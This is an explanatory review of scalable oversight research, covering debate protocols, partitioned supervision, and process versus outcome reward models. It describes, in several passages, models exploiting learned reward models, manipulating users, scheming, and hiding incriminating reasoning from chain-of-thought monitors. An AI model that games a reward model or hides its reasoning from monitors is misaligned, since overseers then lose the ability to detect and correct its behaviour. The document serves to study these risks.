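Non-experts with the divided programs did about as well as experts without them. They took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get a program to pass 68% of its tests. The divided programs helped most on hard problems and little on easy ones.

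Wen and colleagues had GPT-4 divide the programs after showing it examples of divisions that had sped up or slowed down earlier repairs, with the programmers' comments. Its divisions helped more than those made by a mechanical rule that put every loop and condition into its own function. When people guessed which of two divisions would help them repair a program faster, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while the older model GPT-3.5 was right 62.5% of the time after seeing examples. An office that wants to divide reports for its reviewers should therefore time their corrections instead of asking which layout they like.

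Newer models make different mistakes from GPT-4's, and 30 problems is a small sample. Contest programs also suit this approach unusually well because tests show whether the repaired program works, while the housing office has no such test for its report.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions span too many fields for one person to check the answer. A patient's symptoms may point to the heart, the lungs, the nerves or the digestion, and there may be no specialist who knows enough to say which. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes picking one of the four specialists at random for each case and asking her only whether the cause lies in her field. A yes gives the right answer, and a no rules out one wrong answer.

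Those wrong answers are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. Suppose the specialists rule out an answer in 300 cases, and the system had given exactly that answer in 30 of them. A wrong diagnosis by the system could be any of three, and the random choice of specialist exposes it only a third of the time. The 30 exposed errors therefore stand for about 90, so the system is wrong in 30% of cases. In general, with *K* possible answers and a share *q* of cases in which the system avoided the rejected answer, its estimated accuracy is

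(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2),

which here gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Ruling out a wrong answer gives less information than identifying the right one. To match the precision of *n* right answers, the office needs *n*(1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) rejections, where *K* is the number of possible answers and *A* is the system's accuracy. In the medical example, the office needs 386 rejections to match 100 right answers. With 16 possible answers and a system that is right 20% of the time, it needs 7,100.

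The results reflect this drawback. For medical abstracts, the estimate from rejections alone was 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary answers. For a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, it was 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary answers. Yin and colleagues also used rejections as the score in an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents, which found arrangements that beat several hand-made ones.

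The researchers generated the rejections from known answers, so no specialist took part. Real specialists will sometimes be wrong, and the formula magnifies their mistakes. With 300 rejections and four options, the estimate drops by one percentage point each time a specialist wrongly rules out a correct answer that the system gave, or by five points with 16 options. The method also needs a fixed list of answers, and it measures how reliable a system is overall without showing whether a particular patient's diagnosis is right.

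### Correct parts and a wrong whole

A reviewer may judge every part correctly and still miss an error in the whole. Suppose every rent in the housing report is now correct, and the report concludes that rents rose by 40% in ten years. The older figures cover only small towns, while the recent ones include the capital. An economist who checks each rent against its source will approve them all, even though the conclusion is wrong.

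Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, centre their case against relying on present methods on this problem. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, also helped propose debate. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. People and agents then combine the results to estimate the probability that the next system is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Ten studies that each suggest the system is not scheming make a strong case if they fail independently, but they fail together if they all assume the same false theory of how AI systems behave.

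A reviewer who knows exactly how reliable each part is cannot work out how reliable the whole is without also knowing how the parts combine and how their errors are related. Suppose a task has ten parts, each 90% likely to be right. If the whole needs all ten, it is right 35% of the time when errors are independent, 90% of the time when the parts always fail together, and never when exactly one part is wrong every time. If any one part is enough, as with ten studies that each support the same conclusion, the whole fails once in ten billion times when errors are independent and once in ten times when the parts always fail together.

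Human reviewers share biases, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make shared errors more common, because copies of a model have the same training and blind spots. They add that some parts of a task remain matters of judgement however finely people divide it. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a small test model reveals about a more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a task is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far that holds in safety research.

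Christiano and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They argue that a group of copies doesn't have to work efficiently, because a group that does even 10% better than one copy gives the model something to learn from. This addresses the worry that dividing a task wastes effort, but it doesn't help with shared errors, since ten copies that all misread annual rents are no better than one.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the number of parts. An agent would replace a large body of research with a few new studies, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. The better its predictions, the more of the original research the new studies have captured. People would then have fewer results to check and fewer hidden connections to worry about, although a flaw that runs through all the original research could pass into the new studies.

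### What debate can and cannot settle

Debate is another possible answer, since an opponent can attack how the parts fit together as well as the parts themselves. Bob could accept every rent figure and point out that the two averages cover different towns. Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument rests on many weak pieces of evidence, debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack an overconfident one. They warn that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

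Bob must also be able to find the flaw. Suppose a huge number is the product of two primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides her claim into a thousand smaller ones, each that the number has no factor in a certain range between 2 and its square root. One of these is false. Bob can show with a quick test that the number is not prime, but to identify the false claim he would have to find the factor, which may be beyond any computer. Alice may not know the factor either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) discusses this difficulty, called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and also uses primality testing as its example.

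In the paper's proposed protocol, Bob gives a probability for each smaller claim instead of naming the false one. If nobody with realistic computing power can tell the false claim from the true ones, Alice can't exploit it, because she can't identify it either. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, Bob's probability is off by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of smaller claims. That error is harmless only if the main answer doesn't depend on such small differences, so the protocol is better suited to arguments that can tolerate small errors than to those that depend on a single fact.

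The original theory also required too much of the honest side, which might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can always succeed by simulating a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent with exponentially more computing power. These protocols also work for AI systems that behave partly at random, which the original theory could not handle.

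These proofs need only a few human judgements, so each one matters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person may carry out a check wrongly, and states its guarantees in terms of how often that happens and how often a check done correctly still lets a false claim through. Each debate about rents has ten checks, so an economist who made a mistake in 2% of her checks would make at least one in about 18% of debates.

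The same paper summarizes earlier experiments that compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge accepts or rejects it. Judges were less accurate under consultancy, and human judges often went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A person deciding whether to accept a single agent's report is in a similar position. But the consultants had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the advantage of debate may be smaller with an agent that is usually right.

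In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Their accuracy rose from 41% before the debates to 58% afterwards, a real improvement that still left more than four in ten judgements wrong. On related topics, accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, which could easily be chance. Weaker AI models did not correct their judgements through debate, which matters for any plan to let a model judge most debates in a person's place, although a model trained to imitate human judges might do better. *AI safety via debate* had already raised the concern that people favour arguments for what they believe, and suggested majority votes and training for judges.

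A stronger debater may be harder to oversee. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues compared four games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the stronger system improved.

Debate is of little use when both sides make the same mistake. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two models discuss a question together instead of defending fixed positions, and compares this with debate on questions where the models initially disagreed. If both models had read €9,600 as a monthly rent, they would have agreed on €817, and the judge would have had no dispute to settle under either method.

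*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out four conditions that must hold for debate to make an AI research agent safe to use inside an AI company. The agent must have become good at debate, and being good at debate must imply that it is mostly honest. It must not become much less honest while in use, which the sketch tries to ensure through continued training. Finally, some errors in its work must be acceptable. A housing office that publishes 500 local reports can correct a few wrong ones, but a company that releases a dangerous AI system because of one wrong safety assessment may have no chance to correct the mistake.

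## Grading each step or only the result in training

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all use human judgements to train a model. Developers also have to decide where in the model's work to apply those judgements. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each step, while *outcome supervision* gives it only on the final result. Researchers have compared the two mostly on mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a person can check each line.

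### A right answer from a wrong step

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models on school math problems. In one problem, a leaking boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet Julia rows. She takes 16 seconds to row 20 feet, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The table shows how a model trained only on final answers calculated how much water the boat would take on before reaching shore, with the labels each kind of supervision would give.

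| Main steps of the solution | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She rows 20 / 16 = 1.25 feet per second | Correct | Correct |
| The shore is 64 × 1.25 = 80 feet away | Correct | Correct |
| For every 10 feet, the boat takes on 2 / 10 = 0.2 litres | Correct | Incorrect |
| Over 80 feet, it takes on 1.6 litres | Correct | Incorrect |
| Final answer: 16 | Correct | Incorrect |

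The boat takes on 0.2 litres per foot, not per ten feet, so 1.6 litres is wrong too. The model then gave 16 as its final answer, which happens to be right but contradicts its own calculation. Outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, including a confusion of units that would make other answers wrong.

For process supervision, Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that is false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every step before the mistake was labeled correct, and the mistake and all later steps were labeled incorrect.

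### From step labels to a score for the solution

People can't label every solution a model writes, so developers use their labels to train a reward model that predicts the rest. For a problem *q* and a solution *x* with steps *x*₁ to *x*_*T*, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two kinds as

*p* = ORM(*q*, *x*) and *p*_*t* = PRM(*q*, *x*₁, …, *x*_*t*).

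The outcome reward model (ORM) gives a single probability that the final answer is right. The process reward model (PRM) gives a probability for each step, based on the problem and everything written so far. In *OpenR* (2024), an open-source version, the PRM is a language model that reads a solution and predicts a plus or a minus at the end of each step. It is trained to predict the sign given in the data.

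The program has to combine the step scores to choose between whole solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is right. Six steps at 0.95 each give 0.74, but if one step scores only 0.2, the product drops to 0.15. Multiplication slightly favours short solutions, since twelve steps at 0.95 give only 0.54. Using the lowest step score avoids this but solved three fewer of the 500 test problems, so the choice made little difference.

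### The first comparison, on school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained one model using only final answers, by having it write many solutions and learn from those with the correct answer. They trained another to imitate solutions written by people. Each model wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one. People then looked for mistakes in the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each system.

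| Trained on | Solution selected by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the model trained only on final answers was much more likely to reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. Most of that difference came from the human solutions. With those solutions included, replacing the ORM with a PRM changed the last column by about two solutions in 200, which could easily be chance.

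The ORM did so well because it had apparently learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer itself. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, where bad steps more often lead to results that people rate highly.

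Sounder reasoning may also help in deciding when to ask a person. When the PRM could decline the 30% of questions it was least sure about, wrong answers fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. They fell threefold when the model trained only on final answers could decline the same share.

### A larger comparison, on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems from the MATH dataset and models based on GPT-4. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. The researchers published the labels as PRM800K. The resulting PRM, choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, selected a correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it was right on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an ORM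 and 61.3% for majority voting.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the labels. The researchers therefore used the large PRM instead of the labellers to grade solutions, and trained smaller reward models on the same solutions with either step labels or outcome labels. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data tested.

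Lightman and colleagues think the reason is that an ORM has to infer where a solution went wrong. On a hard problem where 95% of solutions fail, learning that one more has failed provides only 0.07 bits of information. If the first mistake is equally likely to be at any of ten steps, identifying that step adds 3.3 bits.

The result is consistent with the earlier one. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels, about one-eightieth as many as Lightman and colleagues, who found that a few step labels are about as useful as many outcome labels. Because Lightman and colleagues judged every selected solution by its final answer, their experiment shows that step labels help a reward model find right answers, but not how often the reasoning behind those answers was sound.

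### Sending people the convincing mistakes

Labellers spent much of the first phase of the OpenAI project on long, uninteresting solutions, and that phase yielded only about 5% of the final data. For the second phase, the researchers chose the solutions more carefully. In each of ten rounds, the generator wrote many solutions to every problem, a program discarded those with right answers, and people labelled the remaining solutions that the current PRM rated most highly. The researchers retrained the PRM on the new labels before the next round.

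Marking a mistake does little to improve the PRM if it already gives the solution a low score. It is more useful to label solutions that score highly but have a wrong answer, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step, which the labeller can then find. Only 13% of the solutions labelled in the second phase reached the correct answer, compared with 85% in the first. Even so, 74% of the labelled steps were correct, because most solutions start with correct steps before the first mistake.

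Using the large PRM in place of human labellers, Lightman and colleagues estimated that this kind of selection makes each label about 2.6 times as useful. At that rate, 800,000 selected labels would be as useful as about two million labels on random solutions. However, they used one fixed model to select all the solutions in this simulation. When they tried retraining that model along the way, as they had when collecting human labels, the process became unstable and brought no further gain.

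The method also misses errors like the one in the boat problem. Because the program discards solutions with right answers, a labeller would rarely see one that reached 16 by a wrong step. The method requires an answer key, so an office that wanted to send its editor the most convincing wrong housing reports would first have to know which reports were wrong.

Both groups also checked their labellers. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed DeepMind's test. At OpenAI, labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Later rounds included more test questions at random, and the researchers dropped labellers whose work became too poor.

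### What a human label costs

Neither group reported how long each label took, but their data show how much labeling each scheme required from people.

| Scheme | What people supply | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers | One answer per problem, which a program can reuse for every solution | 1 to 4 tokens per problem |
| Human solutions | One worked solution per problem | Hundreds of tokens per problem |
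| Step labels | A judgement on each step of each solution, up to the first mistake | About 11 labels per solution and 67 per problem in PRM800K |
| Automatic step labels | One answer per problem | No step labels, but much more computing |

When a program can check final answers, grading them takes far less human effort than grading each step. Lightman and colleagues point out that this difference nearly disappears without an answer key. A person judging whether a solution is right must read until she finds a mistake, and by then she knows which step to mark.

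That is less true of an agent's work. The editor who notices a wrong rent in the finished report can reject it at once, but to label the faulty step she has to find where the error was introduced. In Who&When, this took experts nearly half an hour per run.

### Step labels without people

Several groups have tried to derive step labels from final answers. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how two earlier systems, Math-Shepherd and MiPS, do this. A model continues a solution many times from the end of a given step, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the label for that step. Shen and colleagues did much the same when they restarted agents in the middle of failed runs. Labeling a ten-step solution with 16 continuations per step requires the model to generate 160 continuations, but no person has to read them.

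These labels show whether a model tends to reach the right answer from a step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is right. A model that continues from the wrong third step of the boat problem may still answer 16, as the original did, and if enough continuations do so, the step will count as sound. A correct step towards a difficult proof can look bad because the model seldom manages to finish. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore uses a logic program to help generate faulty reasoning, so the developers know in advance where the first error is. It also notes that, on recent benchmarks, models still struggle to find the first error in a solution.

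In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a program, rather than a learned judge, checks each step against the declared inputs and outputs of the operation it uses. In the housing report, this check would catch a word where a number belongs, but it would accept an annual rent as a monthly one unless someone had declared the unit.

Meanwhile, developers of *reasoning models*, which write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, have largely gone back to outcome supervision. They typically use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and learns from those that earn a high reward. A program sets the reward by checking the final answer, and this check is hard to fool when the answer is a number. A PRM is easier to fool, because a model trained to raise the PRM's scores can learn to exploit its mistakes without reasoning any better, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns.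 Uesato and colleagues saw only benefits from training against an ORM, another learned judge, instead of final answers. It lowered the share of faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%, but they trained for just five rounds, which gave the model little opportunity to find the ORM's weaknesses.

### Scoring the steps of an agent

Step scores are more important for training agents than for training mathematics programs, because a single grade at the end gives little indication of which of several hundred actions to change. But the usual sources of step labels work badly for agents. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out that people would have to read very long runs, and that a program can't try 16 continuations from a step that sends an email or deletes a file.

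Their alternative compares two versions of the same model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. If *π*₀(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the earlier version takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability for the later version, the score is

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *β* log [*π*(*a*|*s*) / *π*₀(*a*|*s*)],

where *β* is a positive constant from the training. Suppose that training raised the probability that the housing agent opens the source of a figure from 10% to 40%, and lowered the probability that it copies the figure from a search result from 30% to 10%. Opening the source then scores 1.39*β* and copying scores −1.10*β*. Oh and colleagues prove that, for a perfectly trained model, this score equals the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better its expected result is than the average for that situation.

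They tested the score on five benchmarks with four families of models. It was better at choosing the best of eight runs than reward models trained for that purpose. It was nearly as good at finding the faulty step in failed runs as a method trained for that task. They chose the best way of combining word-by-word scores for each task, so the results are probably somewhat better than a new user would get.

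The score needs no human labels, but it can only reflect what the original training rewarded. If that training favoured quick answers over checked ones, copying the figure would score higher than opening the source. Calculating the score also requires both versions of the model, and most companies do not release the earlier one.

### Work whose steps have no right answer

Even in mathematics, some steps are neither right nor wrong. OpenAI's labellers could mark a step as neutral if it was valid but unhelpful, or subtly misleading. At DeepMind, pairs of raters usually agreed on the first mistake in the solutions they labelled for training, most of which came from problems that were hard for the model. Their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.34 when they judged whether the reasoning behind a right answer was sound.

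Open-ended work has many more steps of this kind. The housing agent might organise its report by region or by income, and an economist who marks one choice as wrong is training it to follow her preference. A choice may also look poor at first but turn out well. In most of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent had repaired an error. Labelling that stops at the first mistake would mark the rest of such a run as a failure.

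Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when the result can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback otherwise. A chip designer can measure a layout's area and power use without understanding how a machine arrived at it. A housing report has no such measure, so by their rule the office should grade the steps. Many of those steps have no clear right answer either, but the office can still grade the ones that do, such as whether each figure matches its source, and assess the structure when it judges the report as a whole.

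They also give a reason for judging actions one at a time that has nothing to do with accuracy. A model trained on users' satisfaction may learn to manipulate them. If people judge each action separately, an action gets no extra reward for later changing what they want. None of their experiments tested this argument.

### Rewarding the visible reasoning

Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that process supervision is inherently safer than outcome supervision because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. OpenAI now has a policy against grading its models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. The 2023 experiment could not have revealed the problem behind that policy, because it used step labels only to train reward models and never rewarded the model that wrote the solutions.

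A chain of thought is useful to a reviewer because it may show what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But a model rewarded for reasoning that looks honest can learn to leave out the incriminating parts and still misbehave. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* says the company's earlier research showed that this can happen. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that a model's written reasoning need not be the reasoning that produces its answer.

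The same OpenAI post discloses that the policy had failed. A new automated system found that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI found no clear loss of *monitorability*, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It could not rule out harder-to-measure effects, and still expects enough pressure of this kind to do damage. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in an outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

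In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for training its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI recommends this for reinforcement learning and calls it an initial guideline, so the rule is not evidence that no grader sees the reasoning. An earlier policy did not prevent accidents, so a developer who adopts the rule also needs a way to check that its graders comply.

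Training on final answers may also make models less able to disguise their reasoning deliberately. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which models were told to alter their chain of thought, for example by avoiding a certain word. Most succeeded less than 10% of the time, and training on checkable answers reduced the ability more than tenfold. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models whose reasoning was accidentally graded, succeeded in 0.3% of long chains. These results are reassuring, but months of rewards might still change what a model writes, even if it can't make such changes when told to.

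A developer can still reward good steps without rewarding the chain of thought. For the housing agent, the developer could grade the plan, the table of rents and the list of sources, which a person would want to inspect anyway. The chain of thought would remain ungraded, and people or monitors would read it only to look for problems. The developer would have to avoid penalising the agent for what they found there, because an agent that loses reward for admitting a guess may stop admitting it.
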